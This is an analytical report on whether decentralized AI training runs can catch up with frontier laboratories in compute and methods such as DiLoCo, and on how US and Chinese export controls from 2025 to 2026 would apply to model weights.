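By Epoch AI's count, the largest decentralized pre-training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2025. Grok 4, a model from the US company xAI, had taken about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 1,000 times as much. Decentralized runs were growing faster, however. They had become 600,000 times larger since 2020, or about 20 times larger each year, while the leading laboratories' largest runs had recently grown about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink 4-fold every year:

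years to close the gap = ln(gap) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5)

Decentralized runs would take 5.0 years to close a 1,000-fold gap in training computation. Epoch estimates five and a half years, which fits a gap of about 2,000-fold. Epoch probably had in mind something closer to the gap between Consilience and Grok 4, which took about 1,700 times as much computation. By either estimate, decentralized runs would catch up around 2031.

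The answer depends heavily on the growth rates. A 600,000-fold increase over five full years is only 14-fold a year. The laboratories may also slow down. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so runs can keep growing 5-fold a year only if they last longer or use an ever larger share of the world's chips.

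| Yearly growth of decentralized runs | Yearly growth of the largest runs | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5-fold | 5.0 |
| 14-fold | 5-fold | 6.7 |
| 5-fold | 5-fold | never |
| 20-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.3 |
| 5-fold | 2.5-fold | 10.0 |

Recent decentralized runs have grown much more slowly than 20-fold a year. Covenant-72B, reported in March 2026, was eight times as large as INTELLECT-1, which finished in November 2024. That is growth of about 5-fold a year, the same rate as the leading laboratories. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but there is good reason to expect slower growth. The projects of 2020 were small demonstrations, and much of the later increase came from replacing ordinary computers with data-centre chips, which organisers can do only once.

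The largest runs have probably grown too. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, and Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as much training compute, but laboratories rarely publish such figures. If the largest runs kept growing 5-fold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run of November 2026 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 8,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

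### Folding@home, Bitcoin and idle chips

To see how long fast growth could last, Epoch AI compared decentralized training with three other pools of computing power. The table gives the size of the training run each would allow in 100 days. Epoch did not estimate a run for idle chips, so the last row assumes that trainers get 1 percent of the world's AI chips and use them at 36 percent of peak speed, as INTELLECT-1 did across three continents.

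| Pool | Size | Run in 100 days | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 44 times |
| Money invested in Bitcoin mining | about $30 billion | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6,000 times |
| 1 percent of AI chips, end of 2025 | equivalent of 157,000 H100s | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,000 times |

The Folding@home figure is its peak speed multiplied by the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days. The resulting run would be about as large as those behind GPT-4 and Llama 3, and a twenty-fourth the size of Grok 4's. The estimate is generous because it counts every operation as useful training. Epoch assumes that training in data centres uses 30 percent of the chips' speed, and the same discount would reduce the run to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Folding@home also did not have to exchange gradients, as a training run would.

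Epoch valued Bitcoin's mining equipment by multiplying the network's speed, 943 exahashes per second, by a mining company's cost of $30 million per exahash. Mining machines cannot train models, but the same sum would pay for an AI data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Miners bought their machines because the network pays them in coins they can sell, and a training network would have to offer a similar return. Bittensor pays contributors in its own tokens, and Pluralis hopes to sell access to its models, but neither has attracted hardware on anything like this scale.

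Idle chips are the largest pool in principle. Epoch AI estimated that the world had the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with less than 2 percent of that in the largest data centre. The stock is growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch. But most of these chips belong to large companies, and nobody knows how many are idle long enough to be useful or how many owners would lend them to strangers.

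From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that the largest decentralized networks could become 30 to 3,000 times faster, and that longer training could make their runs 50 to 5,000 times larger. However, its figure for the effective speed of Covenant AI's network looks too high. Epoch put it at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. At that speed, the network would have trained Covenant-72B in six days, but the run took about three months, which implies about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The lower speed also fits the 30-fold margin up to Folding@home much better. The network was therefore probably several thousand times slower than a leading data centre.

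Epoch expected growth to last another three to six years. At 20-fold a year, decentralized runs would use up even a 5,000-fold margin in under three years, so Epoch seems to have assumed slower growth of about 4-fold a year. Meanwhile, if the leading laboratories' largest run grew 5-fold a year from Grok 4's level at the end of 2025, it would take about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP three years later, or 20 times the run that Bitcoin's $30 billion would allow. Cheaper chips would narrow the difference, but the laboratories would pay less for them too.

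### The cost of adding nodes

A decentralized run of the same size as a laboratory's would still produce a weaker model, because nodes that train separately waste some of their work. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how the waste changes with the size of the model and the number of nodes. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo on 1, 2, 4 and 8 nodes, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. Every model above the smallest got 20 tokens of text per parameter. One formula that they fitted to the DiLoCo results is

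L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

L is the loss (the model's error on text it has not seen), N is the number of parameters, and M is the number of nodes. Going from 1 node to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.0116, an increase of 2.4 percent. Offsetting that would take a model 1.28 times as large. Because the amount of training text grows in proportion to N, computation grows with N², so the run would need 1.28², or about 1.6, times as much. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 times from the same experiments.

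For 10,000 nodes, Epoch assumes that each further eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the required computation by another 1.5. Reaching 10,000 nodes takes about 4.4 eightfold increases, and 1.5^4.4 is about 6, so the run would need about six times as much computation as a centralized one. The fitted formula gives nearly nine times. Both estimates extrapolate from measurements on 1 to 8 nodes to more than a thousand times as many, and neither accounts for any effect of model size on the penalty.

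In the experiments, the penalty shrank as models grew. With 8 nodes, the loss was 3.9 percent higher than with data parallelism at 35 million parameters but only 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion. Converted in the same way, the penalty fell from a factor of 2.2 to 1.25. When Charles and colleagues later trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, two nodes did slightly better than data parallelism and four did about 0.3 percent worse. The penalty for a very large model on a few nodes may therefore be small.

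There is little evidence about runs with thousands of nodes. Another formula, in which the exponent of N changes in step with M, predicted the results for the 2.4-billion-parameter model better than the simpler one, but Charles and colleagues had no theory to explain it. In DeepMind's original DiLoCo tests, which used much smaller models, going from 8 nodes to 64 brought hardly any gain.

However, a run with 10,000 computers does not need 10,000 separately trained copies of the model. Each copy in Covenant-72B occupied at least eight chips, and in Pluralis-8B several computers shared the work of one pass through the model. The penalty Charles and colleagues measured applies to separate copies, so organisers can limit it by combining machines into a few large groups, if the connections within each group are fast enough.

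### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

Ordinary DiLoCo reduces total traffic but still sends it in bursts. INTELLECT-1's nodes trained for 38 minutes and then waited several minutes for the exchange to finish. Streaming DiLoCo, which a Google team introduced in 2025, divides the weights into fragments and spreads their exchange over the whole period between bursts. With 24 fragments, each exchanged once every 24 steps, the nodes exchange one fragment at every step. They keep training while the data travels and apply the average a few steps late, which changes the model's quality little if the delay is short. Together with 4-bit rounding, this cuts the bandwidth needed about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism, according to Epoch AI.

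For a run like INTELLECT-1, this nearly removes the bandwidth problem. Exchanging its 8-bit updates over a home connection of 60 megabits per second would take 44 minutes, slightly longer than the 38 minutes of training between exchanges. Home connections would therefore almost be fast enough if the nodes trained while exchanging updates. The obstacle would be the eight H100s that each node needed.

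Epoch AI also estimated how large a model such techniques could train over the connections INTELLECT-1 had. Sending only a quarter of the numbers, in 4 bits each instead of 8, would allow a model 8 times as large. The amount of training text should grow in proportion to the model's size, so the run would take 8 × 8 = 64 times as much computation.

Streaming would add less than the ratio of 38 minutes to 7 suggests, because organisers would train a larger model on more chips, which shortens the time between exchanges and lengthens the exchanges themselves. By Epoch's estimate, a model n times as large has 38 ÷ n^0.7 minutes of training during which to complete 7 × n minutes of communication. The two are equal when n is about 2.7, which Epoch rounds down to 2, giving another 4-fold increase in computation. Together, these steps allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirtieth of Grok 4's.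 Covenant-72B compressed its updates far more than Epoch assumed here, so larger runs may be possible.

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all nodes to keep in step, and a slow or broken one holds up the rest. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed that requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own pace and reports its progress to a central program, the syncer. When a fragment is due, the syncer works as follows:

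1. It waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. In most of the tests, one was enough.
2. It waits a little longer, at most about one training step, so that others can join.
3. It combines their versions of the fragment. A learner's version counts for more if the learner has processed more text, and more text per step, since its last update.
4. It sends the new fragment to all learners, and one that was offline picks up the current weights when it returns.

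The team tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88 percent of the available time on useful training, compared with 58 percent for data parallelism, even when it could drop failed machines and carry on. The resulting 5-billion-parameter models scored almost the same on text tests, averaging 69.8 and 69.7 percent. When the learners ran at different speeds, the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 percent without the short extra wait, but only to 37.0 percent with it.

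In another test, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four permanent learners and added up to twelve more for part of the run, to simulate using chips that are idle at night. With the total computation unchanged, the run finished in 62 percent of the time it took without the extra learners, and the model was no worse. Data parallelism with the same extra chips took 80 percent of its original time.

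*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Several Covenant-72B contributors probably had connections in that range. Google's run was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. By the definitions used so far, however, it was distributed rather than decentralized training, because Google owned every site.

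In a network of independent owners, Decoupled DiLoCo would prevent the kind of instability that INTELLECT-1 suffered when 4 of its 12 nodes dropped out at once. Its syncer merges whatever the learners send, so strangers would still need checks like Gauntlet's to trust each other's contributions. The method gives the leading laboratories the same advantages, so it may not help decentralized runs catch up.

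### A larger run with a single donor

Decentralized training is not the only way to make a large model in public. On 2 September 2026 Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run of Marin, a project that began at Stanford University and publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes. The model is a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December. The usual rule, applied to the active parameters, gives

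6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is about five times the computation used to train Covenant-72B, over a similar three months, but still a two-hundredth of that used for Grok 4. Open Athena, a non-profit, employs all of the project's full-time engineers. The foundation of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and his wife Lori donated the computing power. One donor thus provided more computation than the 70 or more participants in Covenant-72B combined.

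Marin is open in almost every respect except who supplies the chips. It offers researchers more of what they usually want from an open project, including a larger model and a full record of how it was made. But it depends on gifts, which a foundation can stop giving, whereas a network that pays its contributors might keep growing as long as it can pay them.

### Money and chips

Supporters of decentralized training think the same numbers reflect an early stage. Jake Brukhman, who invests in the field, argued in Fair Observer in July 2026 that a decentralized network is a third competitor in the AI race and is closing the gap faster than the United States or China. He also wrote that roughly 80 percent of US AI start-ups build on Chinese open models, and that decentralized training could solve an economic problem those models' developers face. Pluralis' plan to let contributors earn money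 from a shared model addresses a similar problem.

The long-run growth rates support Brukhman's claim about speed, but the growth from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B does not. His article also says the network trains "frontier-scale models", but no decentralized run has come within a factor of 1,000 of Grok 4's scale. The economic argument is stronger, because Bitcoin has attracted tens of billions of dollars in equipment to a network without an owner. This approach has yet to work for AI models, which lose value quickly as better ones appear.

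Announced plans are much larger than the results so far. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post from a cryptocurrency company, described plans by the part of Bittensor that had produced Covenant-72B to train a trillion-parameter model. With 20 tokens per parameter, a conventional model of that size would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 60 years at the speed of the Covenant-72B run. A mixture of experts would take less. On a much smaller scale, BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a press release, reported that the Chutes team had trained an 8-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090 gaming cards for $6,500. The release gives no token count or test scores, so the result is hard to judge.

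Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, argues in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that training a frontier model on ordinary computers connected over the internet is almost impossible, though it might be possible across several small data centres. His reasons are that every link between chips adds a fixed delay, signals in optical fibre travel at only two-thirds of the speed of light, and larger models have more data to send.

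His point about delay applies mainly to chips that exchange data several times a second. Covenant-72B's nodes exchanged data once every 20 minutes, so a delay of a tenth of a second made no difference. Bandwidth remains a serious limit. In simulations by Charles and colleagues, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with DiLoCo and 300 steps between exchanges required 1.7 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy half the time. That is far less than the 324 gigabits per second that data parallelism needed, but 28 times a typical home upload speed. Erdil's distinction between home computers and small data centres therefore seems right, and it matches who has taken part in the larger runs.

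If power shortages push the companies that could afford a frontier run to spread training across several sites, they can do so without slow public internet connections or unknown partners. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen training by at most 5 percent. In 100 days, the sites could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

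Matching one training run would also not be enough to match a laboratory. Epoch AI found that final training runs use only a small fraction of developers' research computing power. Its median estimate for the Chinese company MiniMax, excluding the Hailuo models, was 12 percent. Most of the rest goes to experiments that help determine what to train and how. Decentralized projects can use some of what laboratories learn, as Prime Intellect did with DiLoCo, but laboratories keep much of it private.

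### Other measures of reach

The gap looks smaller when measured by what the models can do. At 5-fold growth a year, a 1,000-fold difference in computation corresponds to a lag of 4.3 years, which puts Covenant-72B level with the largest runs of early 2021. Yet Jack Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, though it was "a bit old fashioned in 2026". Better training data and methods had made up for some of the missing computation. In an extreme case from outside language modelling, Open Athena says that its 1-billion-parameter genetic model MarinDNA is competitive with the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 after training with about 1,980 times fewer FLOP.

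A capability that only the leading laboratories can produce today may be within reach of a decentralized run in a few years. For a government worried about a particular ability, such as help with cyberattacks, that delay matters more than the size of the gap. But by the time a decentralized run can produce that ability, many companies will probably have published models that have it.

Legal thresholds also differ from the frontier in that they stay fixed unless legislators change them. The Chinese draft's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. If decentralized runs grow 20-fold a year from March 2026, they would reach it at the start of 2028. At 5-fold a year, they would reach it in the middle of 2029. At INTELLECT-1's efficiency, a run of that size needs about 33,000 H100s for 100 days, or 0.2 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That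 is a lot for volunteers to supply, but much less than they would need to catch up with the laboratories. The penalty for adding nodes doesn't matter here, because wasted operations also count toward a FLOP threshold.

A network can also skip pre-training and improve a strong open-weight model, as INTELLECT-2 did with Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. A network that started from GLM-5.3 would begin with a far better model than any that a decentralized run has pre-trained.

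Post-training suits scattered computers, but decentralizing it becomes harder as the model grows. At the speed of INTELLECT-2's relay servers, sending out a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits per parameter would take about five hours, and few contributors would have enough memory to hold it. Prime Intellect tried to get around the memory limit in its SYNTHETIC-2 project, where, according to Epoch AI, nodes split a model's layers among themselves to generate training data. For its larger INTELLECT-3 run, however, the company did the reinforcement learning in a centralized setting.

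It is uncertain how much a decentralized network could gain from reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 barely improved on its starting point, and Erdil told Transformer that researchers understand reinforcement learning less well than pre-training. The leading laboratories are putting more of their computing power into reinforcement learning. If that continues, a growing share of a model's capability will come from work that scattered machines can do.

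The good models that a decentralized network could start from now come from companies, many of them Chinese, whose governments can tell them not to publish. If they did, the models already released would remain available but would fall further behind the frontier each year.

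## National controls on weights from January 2025 to November 2026

In January 2025, the United States issued a rule defining which model weights it covered, what counted as sending them abroad and who needed permission, but never enforced it. China published a draft with different definitions in October 2026. The most important difference for decentralized training runs is that the US rule left developers free to post weights online, while the Chinese draft appears to treat a first release as an export.

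### Export category 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses and give each controlled type a code. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau announced the framework that lawyers call the AI Diffusion Rule. According to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025), a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, the rule targets advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. The Bureau put the weights in a new category, 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, a class that also includes blueprints and technical instructions.

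Weights fell into this category if the model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and the developer had kept the weights private. The FLOP threshold, as ChinaTalk notes, first appeared in a 2023 executive order. In its official summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security limits the control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

Sending such weights abroad required a licence, with an exception for allies. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a law firm's alert, the exception covered recipients headquartered in an allied or partner country, or whose ultimate parent company was headquartered in one. There were 18 such places, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Because the exception depended on headquarters, a data centre in Germany run directly by a Chinese company would not have qualified.

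The control also reached beyond US territory. Under a "foreign direct product" rule, the United States claims authority over items made abroad with US technology or equipment. The Bureau wrote such a rule for 4E091, extending the control to weights trained abroad on advanced chips covered by US regulations. Most large runs use such chips, so the control could have applied to a run with no American participants.

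Weights that anyone could download were exempt. The Export Administration Regulations stop applying to technology once the public can obtain it and pass it on without restriction, and posting it on an open website is enough. The Apache licence of INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B meets this condition. A US company could therefore have posted the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on Hugging Face, making them available worldwide, including in China, but would have needed a licence to send them privately to one customer in Brazil.

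*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule for covering only a narrow class of closed models and leaving most open development alone. The exemption made sense for weights that were already on thousands of computers, where a licence requirement would have achieved nothing. It is harder to justify for unreleased weights, which a control could still have kept in the country.

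### From non-enforcement to rescission

The rule took effect at once, but the Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters 120 days from publication to comply with most of it. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the deadline as 15 May 2025. By then Trump had replaced Biden as president, and shortly before the deadline the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also promised to rescind the rule formally and write a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

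The replacement, a rule on remote access to chips, took a year and a half and came into effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it deletes category 4E091, along with the related foreign direct product rule and the licence exception for allies. Its new requirements concern chips, and Holland & Knight lists no new control on weights among them.

The US weight control was in the regulations for 22 months, but nobody had to comply with it. There is therefore no record of how the Bureau would have treated a tenth of a model, a compressed update or a group of unidentified volunteers.

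### The letters on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce restricted two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by writing to Anthropic, which had released them only days before. The department required a licence for exporting either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

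The department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence without first issuing a public rule. The trigger was apparently a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on chip and AI policy, describes the requirement for foreigners inside the country as a "deemed export" control. He says the Biden administration exempted most emerging technologies from such controls because it feared the effect on US businesses.

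Customers used these models over the internet, and Anthropic had not published their weights. The letter therefore restricted access to a service, which is legally more doubtful than restricting the transfer of a file. The Bureau had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). That advice concerned rented computers, but the same reasoning could apply to a hosted model.

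A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with additional safeguards, while in July only approved US institutions could use Mythos 5. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a 6 July bulletin from the Shenzhen city agency 深圳市商务发展促进中心, reports instead that Commerce had revoked its order on Anthropic's main models. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic itself chose to keep Mythos 5 restricted.

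It is uncertain whether Commerce currently restricts any particular model. There has been no category for weights since November, but the June letters did not rely on one. Neither letter appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules, so a similar letter to another company could be in force without outsiders knowing. The November rule gives the Bureau another power to notify companies individually, though that power is part of a set of controls on chips.

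Commerce can send a letter only to a party it can identify. It could have written to Prime Intellect or Pluralis, which controlled who joined their runs, or to Covenant AI, which announced Covenant-72B under its own name. It would have known most participants in the Covenant-72B run only by their cryptographic addresses, so it could not have written to them.

### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the draft by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 6 of the AI technologies would be prohibited from export and 17 would be restricted, so exporting them would require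 a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the catalogue is based on the law on foreign trade and the regulations on technology imports and exports, which are separate from China's controls on dual-use goods.

Most of the AI prohibitions concern sensitive data or uses. They include bans on models trained on "core data" and offered as services, AI agents for defence, critical infrastructure or central government systems, and tools that use AI to write malicious code and disguise it from security software. Core data is the most sensitive class in Chinese data law.

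Large models in general come under the restricted list. Exporting their core technology would require a licence if a model meets any one of three thresholds:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the top ten in the world in public evaluations, whether for overall performance, specialised skills, number of uses, safety, training efficiency or something else.

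ChinaTalk lists the core technology as weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies that supplying any one of these separately may count as supplying core technology, even if the recipient never gets the complete model. A Chinese organiser would therefore be unlikely to avoid the draft by giving each foreign participant a few of the model's layers, as Pluralis did.

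No released Chinese model has yet reached the computing threshold. The largest have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, according to ChinaTalk, which attributes this to China's chip shortage. Four models exceed the parameter threshold, among them Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Chinese developers often build mixture-of-experts models, which can have very many parameters without needing much computation.

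A decentralized run might also cross the parameter threshold long before the computing one. The name of one of the four models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, suggests 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for any one token. Training a model of that shape on the 1.1 trillion tokens that Covenant-72B processed would take

6 × 95 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is only about 1.3 times as much computation as Covenant-72B took. The model would probably be poor after so little text for its size. At 16 bits per weight it would also fill 4.8 terabytes, about three times the chip memory of a Covenant-72B node, so the participants would have to divide it between them. But the draft would cover it, whether or not it was any good.

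The top-ten threshold is the least predictable because the draft does not name a ranking body and rankings often differ. According to ChinaTalk, a place on one narrow list could be enough to meet it. No decentralized model has come near the top ten for overall performance, but a ranking for training efficiency could conceivably include one.

Another entry covers models offered as services after training on "important data", which The Straits Times describes as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. The newspaper treats training on such data as a condition for the thresholds to apply, but the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats it as a separate ground for restriction. The firm is probably right, because it says the exceptions for important data do not affect the thresholds. One exception is for data that the public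 can lawfully obtain, and another is for models in which important data make up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data and several safeguards are in place. Decentralized projects have mostly trained on public web text, so the thresholds matter more for them.

The ministry also told journalists how it would distinguish exports from services, in answers reprinted by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Restricted technology is exported when it moves from inside China to outside. Offering access through a programming interface, a website or an app is not an export, nor is providing a lightweight version that runs on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export, although a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. China would thus control transfers of restricted model files but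 not remote access to the models, whereas Commerce's June letters restricted access while published weights remained exempt.

### When publication counts as an export

The draft excludes AI technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so anyone may pass on weights that are already public. The ministry promised an automatic licence for releasing a restricted technology as open source. It described this as practically allowing export on filing. The ministry apparently regards first publication as an export, since a developer would not otherwise need a licence.

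How much of a barrier this would be depends on how automatic the licence is. Shivam reports that Alex Colville, who studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, finds its practical meaning unclear and thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies. Even an automatic licence requires the developer to identify itself and describe the model, and it gives the ministry a point at which it could start to refuse.

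One part of Announcement 48 is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register with the ministry beforehand, and they must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The requirement covers exports that had begun but were not complete. It applies to

- transferring ownership of a technology abroad,
- licensing domestic technology for use abroad,
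- a change that puts a foreign owner or controller in charge of domestic technology, and
- any other case that the ministry specifies.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of the second case, and an open licence permits use anywhere in the world. The registration form has a field for exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Two leading companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, seem to have read it that way. By 22 October both had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a state broadcaster's social media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. A registration that takes less than a week hardly restricts publication, but it lets the ministry know which companies are publishing which models.

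The consultation closed on 15 November. Akin wrote on 20 November that both the list of technologies and the activities requiring registration remained unsettled. The rest of the draft was still a proposed amendment on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). ChinaTalk points out that the exclusion for public technology gives developers a reason to release large models before the final version is issued.

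### Whether states can control publication

Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. When one company has trained a model, the obvious chokepoint is that company before release, because it has the only copy and usually a great deal to lose from breaking the law. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered quickly, which suggests that large companies will use a procedure if it is easy enough.

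A data-parallel run weakens this chokepoint because every participant who stays in sync has a complete copy. If there are n participants and each has an independent chance q of publishing in defiance of a ban, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B. If each independently had a 1 percent chance of publishing the weights, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50 percent. A government would have to deter nearly all of them, including those in countries where publication is legal. It would have a stronger chokepoint in a network like Agora, where contributors hold only parts of the model and only Pluralis could publish all of it.

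Requiring a licence for foreign downloads would also in practice ban open release, because people download open weights without identifying themselves and a developer would need to check every user. According to an article in Just Security, this would destroy open access and do little about misuse by people inside the country. The case of Fable 5 suggests that such checks are difficult, since Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans in time even though it had accounts and a working service.

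Such a ban also loses some of its value if similar models are available from elsewhere. Lawfare reported in July 2026 that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the day after the first letter to Anthropic, and advertised it as a model without borders. US government evaluators rated it about level with an American model from six months earlier. A national control on publication can therefore delay the spread of a capability by roughly the lead that the country's developers have over open models elsewhere. A six-month delay may be useful for a dangerous capability because it gives defenders time to prepare. Controlling a model like Covenant-72B, which is years behind, would achieve little.

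### Weights as speech

In the United States, a control on publication would also face a constitutional objection. The First Amendment protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

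Courts dealt with a similar question when the US government required licences for posting encryption software online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeal panel held that source code could be protected speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but left open whether the licensing rules were valid.

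These cases do not settle the matter for weights. The judges reasoned that programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another. Nobody can read 72 billion numbers that way, and a training procedure, rather than an author, set their values. But people design that procedure and select the text, and researchers study published weights much as they study other scientific data. Even if weights count as speech, a court may accept a control aimed at what they can do rather than at any idea they express.

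Vagle's proposal has a practical advantage, because a licensing system with safeguards could survive whichever way the courts decide. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case on film licensing, shows what such safeguards might be. The licensing authority must decide quickly. To forbid publication, it must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. Nothing about the June letters suggests such a procedure, although they concerned access to a service rather than publication.

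The 2025 rule avoided the problem by exempting published weights, so nobody had reason to challenge it on these grounds. If Congress or Commerce later removed that exemption, every American in a data-parallel run could claim a right to publish the copy of the weights stored on their own machine. Participants abroad generally could not, but US law would also be harder to enforce against them.

### Three runs under the two rules

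The comparison covers INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and a hypothetical training run large enough for both rules. It shows what would put a decentralized model outside the scope of each rule, assuming that Commerce had enforced the 2025 US rule and that the Chinese draft were final.

INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters and 6 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, is far below the size thresholds in both rules. Publication would also have exempted it, but only once Prime Intellect released the weights. If the run had been large enough to be covered, that exemption alone would not have applied to the hundreds of exchanges between countries during training.

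Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, is also below the thresholds of both rules. Anyone could join the training run, so if either rule had applied, it would have been hard to say who was exporting weights to whom.

The third run is hypothetical. It takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over 400 times as much as Covenant-72B, and has nodes in the United States, China and Germany that each hold the whole model. The US rule would have applied only once training reached the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, halfway through. By then, the node in China would lawfully have had a half-trained model.

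After the halfway point, a US node could use the exception for allies to send new weights to the German node, provided the owner was headquartered in Germany or another allied country. Sending them to the Chinese node would require a licence. Forwarding them from Germany to China would also require one, since the foreign direct product rule covered weights made abroad on advanced chips.

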